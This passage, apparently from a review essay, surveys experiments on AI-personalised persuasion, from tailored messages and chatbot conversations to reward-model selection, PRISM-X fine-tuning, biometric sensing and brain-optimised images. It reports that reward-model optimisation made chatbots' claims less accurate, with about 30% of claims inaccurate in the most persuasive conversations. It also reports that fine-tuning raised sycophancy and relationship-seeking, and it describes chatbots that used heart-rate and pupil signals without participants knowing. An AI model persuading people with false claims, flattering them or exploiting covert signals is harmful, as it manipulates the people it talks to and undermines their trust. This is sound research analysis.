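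In the first experiment, personalized posts did not receive significantly more than generic ones. In the second, a personalized post received an average of 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about 23%, or a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, so their results must differ because of the new human writers, the new participants or chance. All six posts appeared on one page and drew on the same ten cents, so a personalized appeal may have taken money from the other charities without making anyone more generous.

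Posts tailored to the wrong person raised less money than generic ones in the first experiment, but did about as well in the second, at 11.0%. Readers rated the AI-written mismatched posts less persuasive in both experiments. Such errors matter in practice because a real system has to guess many facts about the recipient. If a correct guess gains 2.6 points and a wrong one loses 2.6, a system that is wrong a quarter of the time gains an average of 1.3 points, half of what it would gain if it were always right.

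Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested replies meant to calm people who post abuse on Reddit. A small language model wrote the generic replies from the abusive comment alone. Six other versions also used context, fine-tuning on examples, or both, and almost 4,800 people rated the results. The best version gave the original model the preceding messages and ten of the commenter's past comments. In one of two rating experiments, people judged its replies significantly better suited to the situation and more likely to persuade the commenter than the generic ones. A version with the preceding messages but no personal history also matched or beat the generic replies, so part of the benefit may come from knowing the conversation rather than the person.

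The four fine-tuned versions did worse than the generic replies on nearly every measure. One of them had the same personal information as the best version, but over 90% of its replies contained no moderation, such as a request to be civil, and about 9% were toxic. The researchers attribute this to the training examples, many of which argued with a comment without addressing its author, or came from ordinary Reddit quarrels. Anyone who tested only this version would have concluded that personalization backfires, when the problem was how the model had been trained.

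### Why the results disagree

The choice of facts about the recipient probably explains some of the disagreement, since a fact is useful only if it predicts how someone will respond to the message. Party should predict a lot about reactions to an immigration bill, and current smoking habits should predict which advice about quitting is relevant. GPT-4 can infer much less from someone's occupation and region about which argument on digital privacy will work. This would also explain why neither Tappin's team nor Hackenburg and Margetts gained anything by adding more facts. The next eight facts may mostly repeat an informative first one, and adding more will not help if none is informative.

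How much personalization adds also depends on the quality of the generic message, as Caffier and colleagues' data on likes illustrate. They scored a like as 1, a neutral response as 0 and a dislike as −1. In their second experiment, personalization raised the average for human-written posts from 0.34 to 0.43. The AI's generic posts already scored 0.65, and personalizing them brought only an insignificant rise to 0.68. The first experiment had the same pattern. Tailoring seems to add less when the writer is better, at least when the writer knows only four demographic facts about the recipient. If that holds generally, improvements in AI could improve the best generic message faster than they increase the benefit of personalizing it.

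Several studies that favour tailoring relied on people's judgements of whether a message would work, so their results deserve less weight than measured changes in opinions, purchases or donations. Caffier and colleagues found correlations of only 0.34 and 0.38 between how persuasive people rated a post and how much they gave. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found that changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Cima and colleagues asked onlookers to guess whether a reply would calm someone else, which is even further from measuring a change in behaviour. They cite a field experiment by Dominik Bär and colleagues in which replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

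Even the better outcomes are weak evidence of a preference shift. Ten of the twelve comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled measured attitudes, one measured intentions and one measured behaviour. Hackenburg and Margetts asked for opinions straight after the message. A woman who buys make-up after seeing an advertisement matched to her may have wanted make-up already, in which case the advertisement changed only where she bought it. The health studies come closest to showing one, because some of them followed people after the messages had stopped. But many people who enrol in a programme to stop smoking already want to stop, so even a lasting change in their behaviour need not reflect a new preference.

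## Experiments on conversation and adaptation to feedback

The writer of a single message can use only what they already know about the reader. A chatbot also gets replies, and its developers can train it on the replies of thousands of earlier users. Researchers often call all of this personalization, but the word covers at least four different things, so their results look more contradictory than they are. Suppose a chatbot is trying to persuade a woman to support a congestion charge in her city.

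1. A profile in the prompt. The operator tells the chatbot beforehand that she is 34, left-leaning and drives to work, and it picks arguments to suit her. This is profile-based tailoring.
2. Replies that answer what she says. She mentions that she drives her mother to hospital, and the chatbot explains how exemptions for patients would work.
3. Training on many people's reactions. The developers have trained the chatbot on thousands of earlier conversations to favour the kinds of reply that changed people's minds. Its training would have been the same if she had never used it.
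4. Adaptation to her own reactions. Statistics leave her cold but examples interest her, so the system gives her more examples from then on.

A chatbot can do all four of these at once, so an experiment has to hold three fixed to measure the fourth, which few experiments do.

### Conversation compared with a fixed message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in December 2025. Its three experiments with British adults covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers count 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, many of whom took part more than once.

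Participants answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and answered the same questions again. They needed only two turns to get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

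Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 pp more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and conversation added 3.60 pp. The paper puts these advantages at 41% and 52%. (The first figure must rest on a different baseline or be a slip, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

The advantage may come partly from answering people's objections, but a nine-minute conversation also gives people more time with the subject and more to read than a 200-word message. The number of facts probably explains at most part of the advantage. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, and the average conversation contained 5.6 claims. At that rate, the claims would account for only 1.7 percentage points, even if the fixed message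 had contained none. A stricter test would have the comparison group read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would be just as long but would answer that person's objections instead of the reader's.

The strategies also differed in how much attention the chatbot paid to the individual. For "deep canvassing", it had instructions to draw out the participant's views and reflect them back before arguing. For "moral reframing", it had to find out what the participant valued and present the policy in those terms. Both did significantly worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic instruction.

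This suggests that elaborate listening doesn't help a chatbot persuade people, at least within ten turns, some of which it has to spend asking questions. The chatbot answered what people said under every prompt, so the result isn't evidence against doing that. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the same strategies might work better for human persuaders, whom people may find more empathetic.

The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. Two sets of conversations with GPT-4o had kept 36% and 42% of their original effect. The fixed message kept about half of its effect, which fell from 6.05 to 3.00 pp, while the effect of the conversations in the same part of the experiment fell from 8.80 to 3.17 pp. Conversation's advantage had therefore almost disappeared, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of about one percentage point.

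### What a profile adds

In about half of the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the chatbot using information about the participant. In the first experiment, the chatbot's prompt included the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In the later experiments, they also used nine other facts, such as age, political party and trust in AI, when fine-tuning the chatbot or choosing its replies.

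This information increased the change in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (pp) across all methods, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 pp, so the gain was about 5%. The paper's supplement lists 11 separate comparisons, with estimates from −0.20 to 0.94 pp.

The researchers infer that different people respond to political arguments in much the same way but, as with the one-way messages, the models may just have used the profiles poorly. A chatbot without a profile can also ask people for their reasons or wait for them to object, so a profile may add little to what the chatbot would soon learn anyway.

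The best-known evidence for a large effect comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans argue randomly assigned sides of topics such as school uniforms in ten-minute written debates. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

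GPT-4 with this personal information had 81.2% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than human debaters without it. The figure therefore combines the effect of the personal information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Every comparison in the table uses the same human baseline.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
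| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The difference between the two GPT-4 rows is the effect of the profile alone. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but they corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). In the corrected estimate, the profile raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07). They now write that this comparison can't conclusively establish an advantage for personalization.

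The estimate is still positive, and a real effect of that size would matter. With 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, though, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none. The debates were also unusual because people had to argue for a side they had not chosen. People became more attached to that side after debating most kinds of opponent, except GPT-4 with a profile. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4, so they suspect that the profile affected which issues GPT-4 raised.

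### A reward model trained on other people's reactions

In their second and third experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues added a reward model, which they made by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, in which they had measured participants' opinions after each conversation. They cut each conversation off at successive turns and trained the model to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant gave the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.

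Whenever a participant sends a message, the chatbot drafts 12 replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scores them all, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one. The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points for the two Llama models in the second experiment and the commercial models in the third.

| Chatbot | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
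| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | 12.74 |

For the open models, the average gain was 2.32 pp over a baseline of 7.3 pp, an increase of about a third. The smaller Llama model, which can run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 pp, with no gain in the second experiment and 0.80 pp in the third.

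The worked model's notation helps to explain why the gains differ. If a chatbot's drafts vary in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with the truth, choosing the best-scoring of n drafts gains about

r·σ·M(n).

M(12) is about 1.63 and M(20) about 1.87, so eight more drafts increase the gain by only 15%. If a chatbot's drafts are similar, σ is small and using the reward model to pick the best one gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this limits the gain for commercial models, because the developers' training makes the models' answers more consistent.

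Imitating successful conversations worked much less well than using the reward model. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations increased the effect by 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A conversation may succeed because the participant was easy to persuade that day, and a model that imitates it also copies the parts that didn't help. The reward model also learned from conversations that failed.

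It is less clear what the reward model selected for. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize information, because the methods that made chatbots more persuasive generally also increased the number of checkable claims they made. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that accounts for only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as better-chosen claims.

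The share of accurate claims also fell by 2.2 percentage points. This looks like a mild case of Goodhart's law, since the reward model was trained to predict persuasion and its score didn't penalize false claims. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive.

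The researchers picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and use of personal information. These conversations had an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

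The reward model was trained on data from many people, but it scored drafts using the current participant's messages as input. It could therefore score one reply highest for someone worried about cost and another for someone worried about fairness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a version without those messages, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from fitting replies to the person. The reward model's training ended before the conversation began, so it could adjust to an unsuccessful reply only through what the person said next.

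### Fine-tuning on one person's ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot trained on someone's own ratings suits that person better than one trained on everybody's. The ratings came from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to various language models in 2023 and each gave about 45 ratings of the replies. The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in two ways.

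Both start from pairs of replies to the same message, one of which the person preferred. Training makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original model. For the pooled version, the researchers combined everyone's pairs without recording whose they were. For the individual version, they added ten "soft tokens" for each person, which are lists of numbers that stand in for words at the start of the prompt. Person i's tokens are a weighted sum:

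eᵢ = wᵢ₁V₁ + wᵢ₂V₂ + … + wᵢₖVₖ

The components V are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w, which describe how much of each component they want. The ratings of all 1,500 people determine what the components represent, so one person's 45 ratings are needed only to estimate that person's weights.

In 2025, 530 of these people returned to compare four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. Besides the two fine-tuned versions, they used the original Llama model and a model with a profile in its prompt. The profile consisted of demographic facts, in some cases with a summary of the person's preferences written by GPT-4o. Each person discussed four subjects with all four chatbots. After the first reply they chose a favourite, and after the conversations they rated each chatbot from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription. (The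 payment was hypothetical.)

| Chatbot | Favourite after first reply | Rating compared with original | Weekly price compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Individual fine-tuning scored more than 9 points higher than the profile but only 1.46 points higher than pooled fine-tuning, which provided three-quarters of the improvement over the original model. People rated the individual version 1.77 points more engaging than the pooled one, but they did not rank it first significantly more often after the conversations.

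This is a fairer comparison than most, because the pooled chatbot is a strong mass-market version. It has the same underlying model and learned from the same ratings as the individual one. It may even be slightly personalized already, since it can learn that people who ask about religion, for example, tend to like a certain kind of answer. The personal ratings were also two years old. They probably had not gone badly out of date, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. (Showing people their old answer may have encouraged them to agree with it.)

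The profile's poor result deserves less weight because the chatbots with profiles gave the shortest replies, and people preferred longer ones. In the first round, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the profile's disadvantage was no longer significant in people's choices and rankings, while individual fine-tuning kept its advantage over the original model. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and did not optimize their prompts, so they don't claim the result holds for prompting in general.

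### Flattery and friendliness

Fine-tuning changed more than the length of the chatbots' replies. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, by 0.50 points. It raised relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend, by 0.63 points, and specificity by 0.46. These figures combine both fine-tuned versions, so they don't show whether training on one person's ratings makes a chatbot more flattering than training on everyone's.

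With length and the other traits held constant, people rated chatbots 4.88 points higher with each additional point of specificity, 2.25 points higher with each point of sycophancy, and 1.11 points higher with each point of relationship-seeking. If these associations were causal, the fine-tuned chatbots' extra specificity would have raised their ratings by about 2.2 points, and their extra sycophancy and relationship-seeking by about 1.8 points combined. People apparently liked the fine-tuned chatbots partly because they were more useful and partly because they were more agreeable, so a company that trains on ratings alone makes its chatbots more agreeable as well as more useful.

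Sycophancy also built up within conversations. When a chatbot was more sycophantic in one turn, the person tended to be slightly more so in the next, and the person's sycophancy had a stronger effect on the chatbot's next turn. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, a more sycophantic user was instead followed by a less sycophantic chatbot. The simulated users put the four chatbots in the right order overall, but when they held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are a reason for caution about the earlier simulations in which language models played the users, particularly about how chatbot and user influence each other over several turns.

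### Heart rate and pupil size

Karpathy imagined optimizing video based on viewers' pupil dilation. *Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, describes a small experiment that gave a chatbot similar signals. The researchers did not train the chatbot on these signals, so the experiment involved adaptation during a conversation rather than the optimization Karpathy imagined.

Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received data after every turn on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with their resting averages. Participants learned halfway through that GPT-4 Turbo could use these measurements.

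Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). On a seven-point scale, people shifted an average of 0.57 points more with the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

These differences are large, but the signals may not have caused them. The researchers gave the chatbot the signals along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply, and they removed both together. Prompting the chatbot to consider how the person felt may have made it more persuasive, even if the measurements added no useful information.

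A preliminary test separated the effects of the signals and the instructions. Four judges found emotional adaptation in the chatbot's replies in 99.6% of cases when it had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the signals. The chatbot evidently needed both to adapt its tone noticeably. But the judges did not assess persuasion, and invented measurements might have worked as well as real ones. Giving the chatbot a different person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would test whether the measurements need to be real.

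The chatbot also asked questions in fewer of its replies when it had the signals (about 68%, compared with 92% without them), and the conversations were slightly shorter. Telling it to ask fewer questions might have had much the same effect, without any sensors.

After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank to an insignificant 0.33 points. The effect on opinions did not clearly shrink, but the sample was too small to say much about this. Participants were always told halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings. People may object to this kind of personalization if they know about it. In the PRISM-X survey, participants rated physiological responses among the least acceptable sources of information for personalizing a chatbot, and their own stated preferences and ratings among the most acceptable.

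### Which adaptation has measured gains

The evidence is strongest for gains from training on many people's reactions. This training made open models about a third more persuasive and produced most of the improvement that people noticed in PRISM-X. It improves the version everyone gets, so it helps a mass-market chatbot as much as a personalized one.

For commercial models, most of which were already more persuasive, it is much less clear whether the reward model or profiles help more. The reward model made commercial models about 6% more persuasive, and profiles added about 5% across all the models tested. The margins of error overlap, so a company with a strong chatbot might gain about as much from either. OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but OpenAI has not disclosed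 enough about its methods to show whether users' reactions were responsible.

Conversation clearly has a larger effect than a short fixed message at first, but no experiment has shown how much of that comes from answering the individual. Adapting a chatbot to one person's own reactions made people like it slightly more. The evidence on whether it changes their opinions comes from 24 people and a comparison that also changed the instructions. These results favour the sceptics for now, but they don't properly test Karpathy's argument, which concerns a system that keeps collecting reactions and improving. The individual version in PRISM-X learned from about 45 old ratings per person and then stopped learning.

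Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models now exist. A newer model may infer more from the same profile or the same 45 ratings, though its generic replies would probably be better too.

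## Experiments that generate images from a person's own responses

The chatbots in PRISM-X learned from ratings people gave two years earlier, whereas in some laboratory experiments a generator makes a picture, researchers measure how a brain responds to it, and the measurement shapes the next picture. This resembles Karpathy's proposal to optimize video against viewers' pupils and Baerends's experiments with painted eggs. The clearest results come from monkeys. None of these experiments, in monkeys or people, tested whether preferences changed afterwards, so they are evidence only about how strong a personalized stimulus can be.

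### Evolving a picture for one neuron

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques, a part of the brain that responds to complex shapes such as faces and bodies. Their generator was a neural network that had learned from over a million photographs to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment ran the same loop:

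1. Generate. The network draws 40 pictures, which are random grey textures in the first round.
2. Record. The monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode picks up how much the neuron fires.
3. Keep the best. The ten lists of numbers behind the most effective pictures go into the next round unchanged.
4. Vary. The program makes 30 new lists by mixing old ones, favouring those that caused more firing, and altering some numbers at random.
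5. Repeat, for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

This search gets around the problem that a viewer is not differentiable, because it needs only a score for each picture.

Firing in response to the generated pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures mostly stayed level or fell slightly. Neurons' strongest responses to generated pictures differed significantly from their strongest responses to natural ones in 25 of the 46 experiments, and were higher in 24 of those.

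A full run tries about 7,500 different evolved pictures, while the natural set had at most 2,550, so the evolved set had a better chance of containing the strongest picture. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Ponce and colleagues ran the same search on units of an artificial neural network, most of the evolved pictures activated their unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did.

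The evolved pictures did not look natural. One neuron responded best to photographs of monkeys' heads and torsos, but its evolved pictures showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. Another neuron was among the few that responded more strongly to a natural picture, by 3.7% of its maximum firing rate. It responded best to photographs of an animal caretaker in the mask and gown worn on daily visits, and its evolved pictures somewhat resembled that person. Monkeys are not born with a response to laboratory gowns, so the search had probably found something that depended on the animal's own experience.

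Ponce and colleagues also ran something like a mass-market version, using the average firing across an array of up to 32 recording sites to guide the search. In three monkeys, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites responded more strongly as the pictures evolved. One picture can evidently work for nearly a whole population of neurons, although it didn't in the first monkey.

### Predicting the neuron instead of asking it

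Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) trained the equivalent of a reward model to predict how each neuron would respond, then computed pictures that the model predicted would drive a chosen neuron as hard as possible. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the aim was to push a neuron far beyond its usual response to natural images, and the pictures did not resemble natural objects. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, which reuses the recordings, describes data from three macaques and a natural set of 640 grey images, each showing a computer-drawn object on a random background. Exceeding a neuron's strongest response to those 640 images is a much easier test than exceeding its strongest response to a million photographs.

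A predictive model can test any number of candidates without tiring the animal, but its predictions may be wrong for unusual pictures. Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved pictures could outdo even pictures optimized with the best available models of the neurons. This gives some support to Karpathy's side, because it suggests that live feedback from an individual can find things a model misses. However, the method required an implanted electrode and up to three hours of looking.

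A neuron's strong firing also doesn't mean that the animal likes the picture. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, which reports newer experiments of this kind, notes that one neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

### One person's brain against the group's

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) compared pictures optimized for one person with pictures optimized for people in general. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

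The researchers started with models of the brain responses of eight people, who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs in a scanner, and averaged them into a group model. They studied three brain regions, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and words respectively. For each region, they used the group model to choose the 40 most activating photographs from a set of 72,000 and to generate 40 new pictures. They then scanned six new people while they looked at the images for two seconds each.

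The generated pictures activated their target regions more than pictures chosen for an average response did, but not significantly more than the best photographs in any of the three regions. They did worse than those photographs in the word region, probably because the generator drew things that normally carry text, such as bottles and speedometers, without any readable words. They produced more activation than the best photographs in two untargeted regions, one for faces and one for bodies.

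For a second scan, Gu and colleagues built a personal model for each of the six people from that person's responses to the 480 pictures in the first scan. Each model was a weighted sum of the original eight models, much as PRISM-X described each person by weights on shared components. The researchers optimized new pictures for one face region, the first fusiform face area, and showed them alongside the group pictures and pictures made for the other five people. The table gives the advantage of a person's own generated pictures, in normalized brain activity. The regions run from earlier to later stages of face processing, and an asterisk marks differences that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

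| Face region | Over group's generated pictures | Over other people's generated pictures | Over best photographs for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital | −0.016 | 0.019 | −0.020 |
| First fusiform (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 | −0.045 |
| Second fusiform | 0.076 | 0.112* | −0.077* |
| Medial temporal | 0.214* | 0.179* | −0.005 |
| Anterior temporal | 0.122 | 0.134* | 0.103* |

Personalized pictures did no better than group pictures in the brain region they were made for. The gains appeared in later regions. Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains may respond alike to the basic layout of a face but differ more in later processing, such as recognizing who it is. That would fit the worked model, in which personalization helps only where responses are private. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and their test for a trend across the five regions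 was not significant (p ≈ 0.10).

Personalizing the choice of photographs had almost no effect, and the only significant difference favoured the group's photographs. Personalization therefore did more for generated pictures than for chosen photographs, though with only six people. Compared with the best photographs for the same person, the generated pictures did significantly better in one region and significantly worse in another, so personalized generation was not clearly better than selection.

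The personal models were also fairly crude. Each used about 2% as much data as one of the original eight models, and a weighted sum of those eight can't represent a peculiarity that none of the eight people had. Across regions and people, more accurate models produced pictures with larger effects, so better models might increase the advantage of personal pictures, though they would probably improve the group pictures too.

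### Video that nobody has watched

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to video, evolving the prompts for a video generator instead of the pictures themselves. Each prompt combined choices such as subject, lighting, camera movement and type of event. A model of the human visual system scored the resulting two-second clips, and the search recombined the best prompts. The search went through 400 still pictures and then 200 videos.

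On average, the evolved videos ranked above about 99.8% of a large set of real clips in predicted brain activity. Roughly one real clip in 500 scored higher, so a catalogue of a million similar clips would contain about 2,000 higher-scoring ones, which a recommender with the same brain model could pick out.

Tang and colleagues also tried an existing method that steers the generator with gradients from the brain model. It failed to make meaningful videos, and its output scored below the average real clip. This result favors Karpathy's remark that rewriting prompts may be powerful enough over his case for gradient descent, though someone may yet find a gradient method that works for video.

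The same model guided the search and scored the results, and no viewer watched the videos in a scanner. A video could score well because of the model's errors, the usual risk with a reward model. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a similar search for pictures that activate models of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Emotional responses are closer to wanting than responses in visual areas are, but this search also optimized the pictures against a model's predictions.

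### Faces, moods and music

Michiel Spapé and colleagues came closest to generating something people like. The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* describes how they showed 30 volunteers hundreds of computer-generated portraits and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The volunteers concentrated on faces they found attractive. Software learned to recognize the brain's response to those faces, and a generator combined the features of those faces into new ones for each person. In a double-blind test against matched controls, the new faces fitted people's preferences with over 80% accuracy.

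This shows that the system had learned something about what people found attractive, but not that the new faces were more attractive than the best of the original portraits, or than one face made from all 30 people's favourites. Since about half of taste in faces is shared, a single well-made face might have done well with most of the volunteers.

The EEG signal may also have had little to do with desire. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that used EEG in much the same way to generate old or young faces, after people were asked to concentrate on one category. The signal seems to mark whatever someone is looking for, which in the attractiveness experiment was attractive faces. The volunteers could presumably have indicated the same faces by pressing a button.

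In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested EEG responses and ratings as feedback in separate tasks with ten people. In one task, participants memorized a picture, and the system used their EEG responses to generate pictures closer to it. Participants' similarity ratings rose over ten steps. In the other, they rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and the system used only these ratings as feedback. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

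The second task is more relevant to a commercial platform because it needs no sensors. But Li and colleagues compared the later pictures only with the earlier ones, not with pictures optimized for somebody else or with photographs that nearly everyone enjoys. A system that had learned only what most people like, such as puppies, could have produced the same rise. The participants also knew the goals of the study, which may have encouraged them to report feeling better.

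Music suits this kind of loop because it can change while someone listens. *MindMelody* (2026) estimates a listener's mood from EEG, has a language model plan suitable music, and keeps adjusting the music as the mood changes. Listeners rated it more helpful in short sessions. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) attempts something similar with only two forehead electrodes, but has had only a preliminary evaluation. Neither paper shows that personal feedback relaxes people better than a good playlist, or that listeners' taste in music changed.

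### Pictures that two people see differently

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used people's answers as feedback and aimed to change what those people saw. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as a shape between a 3 and a 5, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. Training an image-recognition network on everyone's answers improved its predictions by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, so most of the improvement came from the pooled data, as in PRISM-X.

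The researchers then brought 18 people into the laboratory and trained a network on each person's answers to about 500 digits. For each of 18 pairs of people, they generated digits intended to look like, for example, a 3 to one person and a 5 to the other. Pairs split between the two intended readings about 3 percentage points more often on these digits than on the ambiguous digits from the first round. When they split, each person gave the reading intended for them about 12 percentage points more often.

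These gains are real but small, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of personalization, because the first-round digits were not designed for the pair. A split should go the right way about half the time by luck alone. The experiment does show that a few hundred answers can reveal individual differences even in a task as simple as reading a digit. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the approach to facial expressions, with 22,450 judgements from 66 people. Someone who reads an ambiguous face as angry may well act on it, but this would be a change in perception rather than preference.

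### Why a strong response is not yet a want

Most of these experiments measured responses to pictures the subject had not chosen to look at, whereas the gull had to retrieve the big green egg. A picture shown for two seconds has little chance to change anyone's habits. Some of the effect may also wear off quickly. Ponce and colleagues saw slight declines in some neurons' responses to the reference pictures within a single session, which they attributed to adaptation. The rank order of the neurons' responses was also less consistent for evolved pictures than for natural ones when the pictures were moved, shrunk or rotated, so the effect of a stimulus fitted this closely to one response may depend on the exact conditions in which it evolved.

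Functional MRI also makes it difficult to generate pictures in real time, according to Gu and colleagues, who think that working offline may partly explain why their effects were weaker than those in monkeys. Video platforms can't record their viewers' neurons, but they have far more viewers and time than these experiments do. Months of a noisy signal such as watch time might support a better search than one hour in a scanner.

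Gu and colleagues compared pictures made for the person, for other individuals and for the group. Researchers could also use this comparison to measure people's later free choices, with songs or short videos instead of pictures and without a scanner.

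## What platform data show about tailored and generated content

The laboratory generators had a few hundred users at most, and researchers decided what those people looked at and for how long. A large platform can test a change on millions of people who are free to stop watching, although it mostly records engagement.

### What Netflix gained from personalized selection

Personalized generation has to improve on recommendation systems that already choose content for each viewer. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix stopped personalizing its recommendations.

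The difficulty is that Netflix recommends a title mostly to people who were fairly likely to watch it anyway. The researchers therefore split a title's attraction into two parts and a random term:

attraction of title j to person i = Aᵢ·Bⱼ + βⱼ + chance

B is a list of numbers that describes the title's qualities, and A describes how much the person currently wants each quality, as estimated from what they have watched. The bonus β applies only if the title is recommended to the person. The researchers fitted this model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million Americans, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. To separate the bonus from people's tastes, they used variation in the recommendations that could not be predicted from viewers' records. Some of this variation exists because Netflix experiments with what it shows.

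The model was checked against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million people. Each group saw more titles from one category for five weeks. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes observed in the experiment.

They then used the model to simulate three simpler homepages. Engagement here is the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day, and concentration is the degree to which viewing is limited to a few titles.

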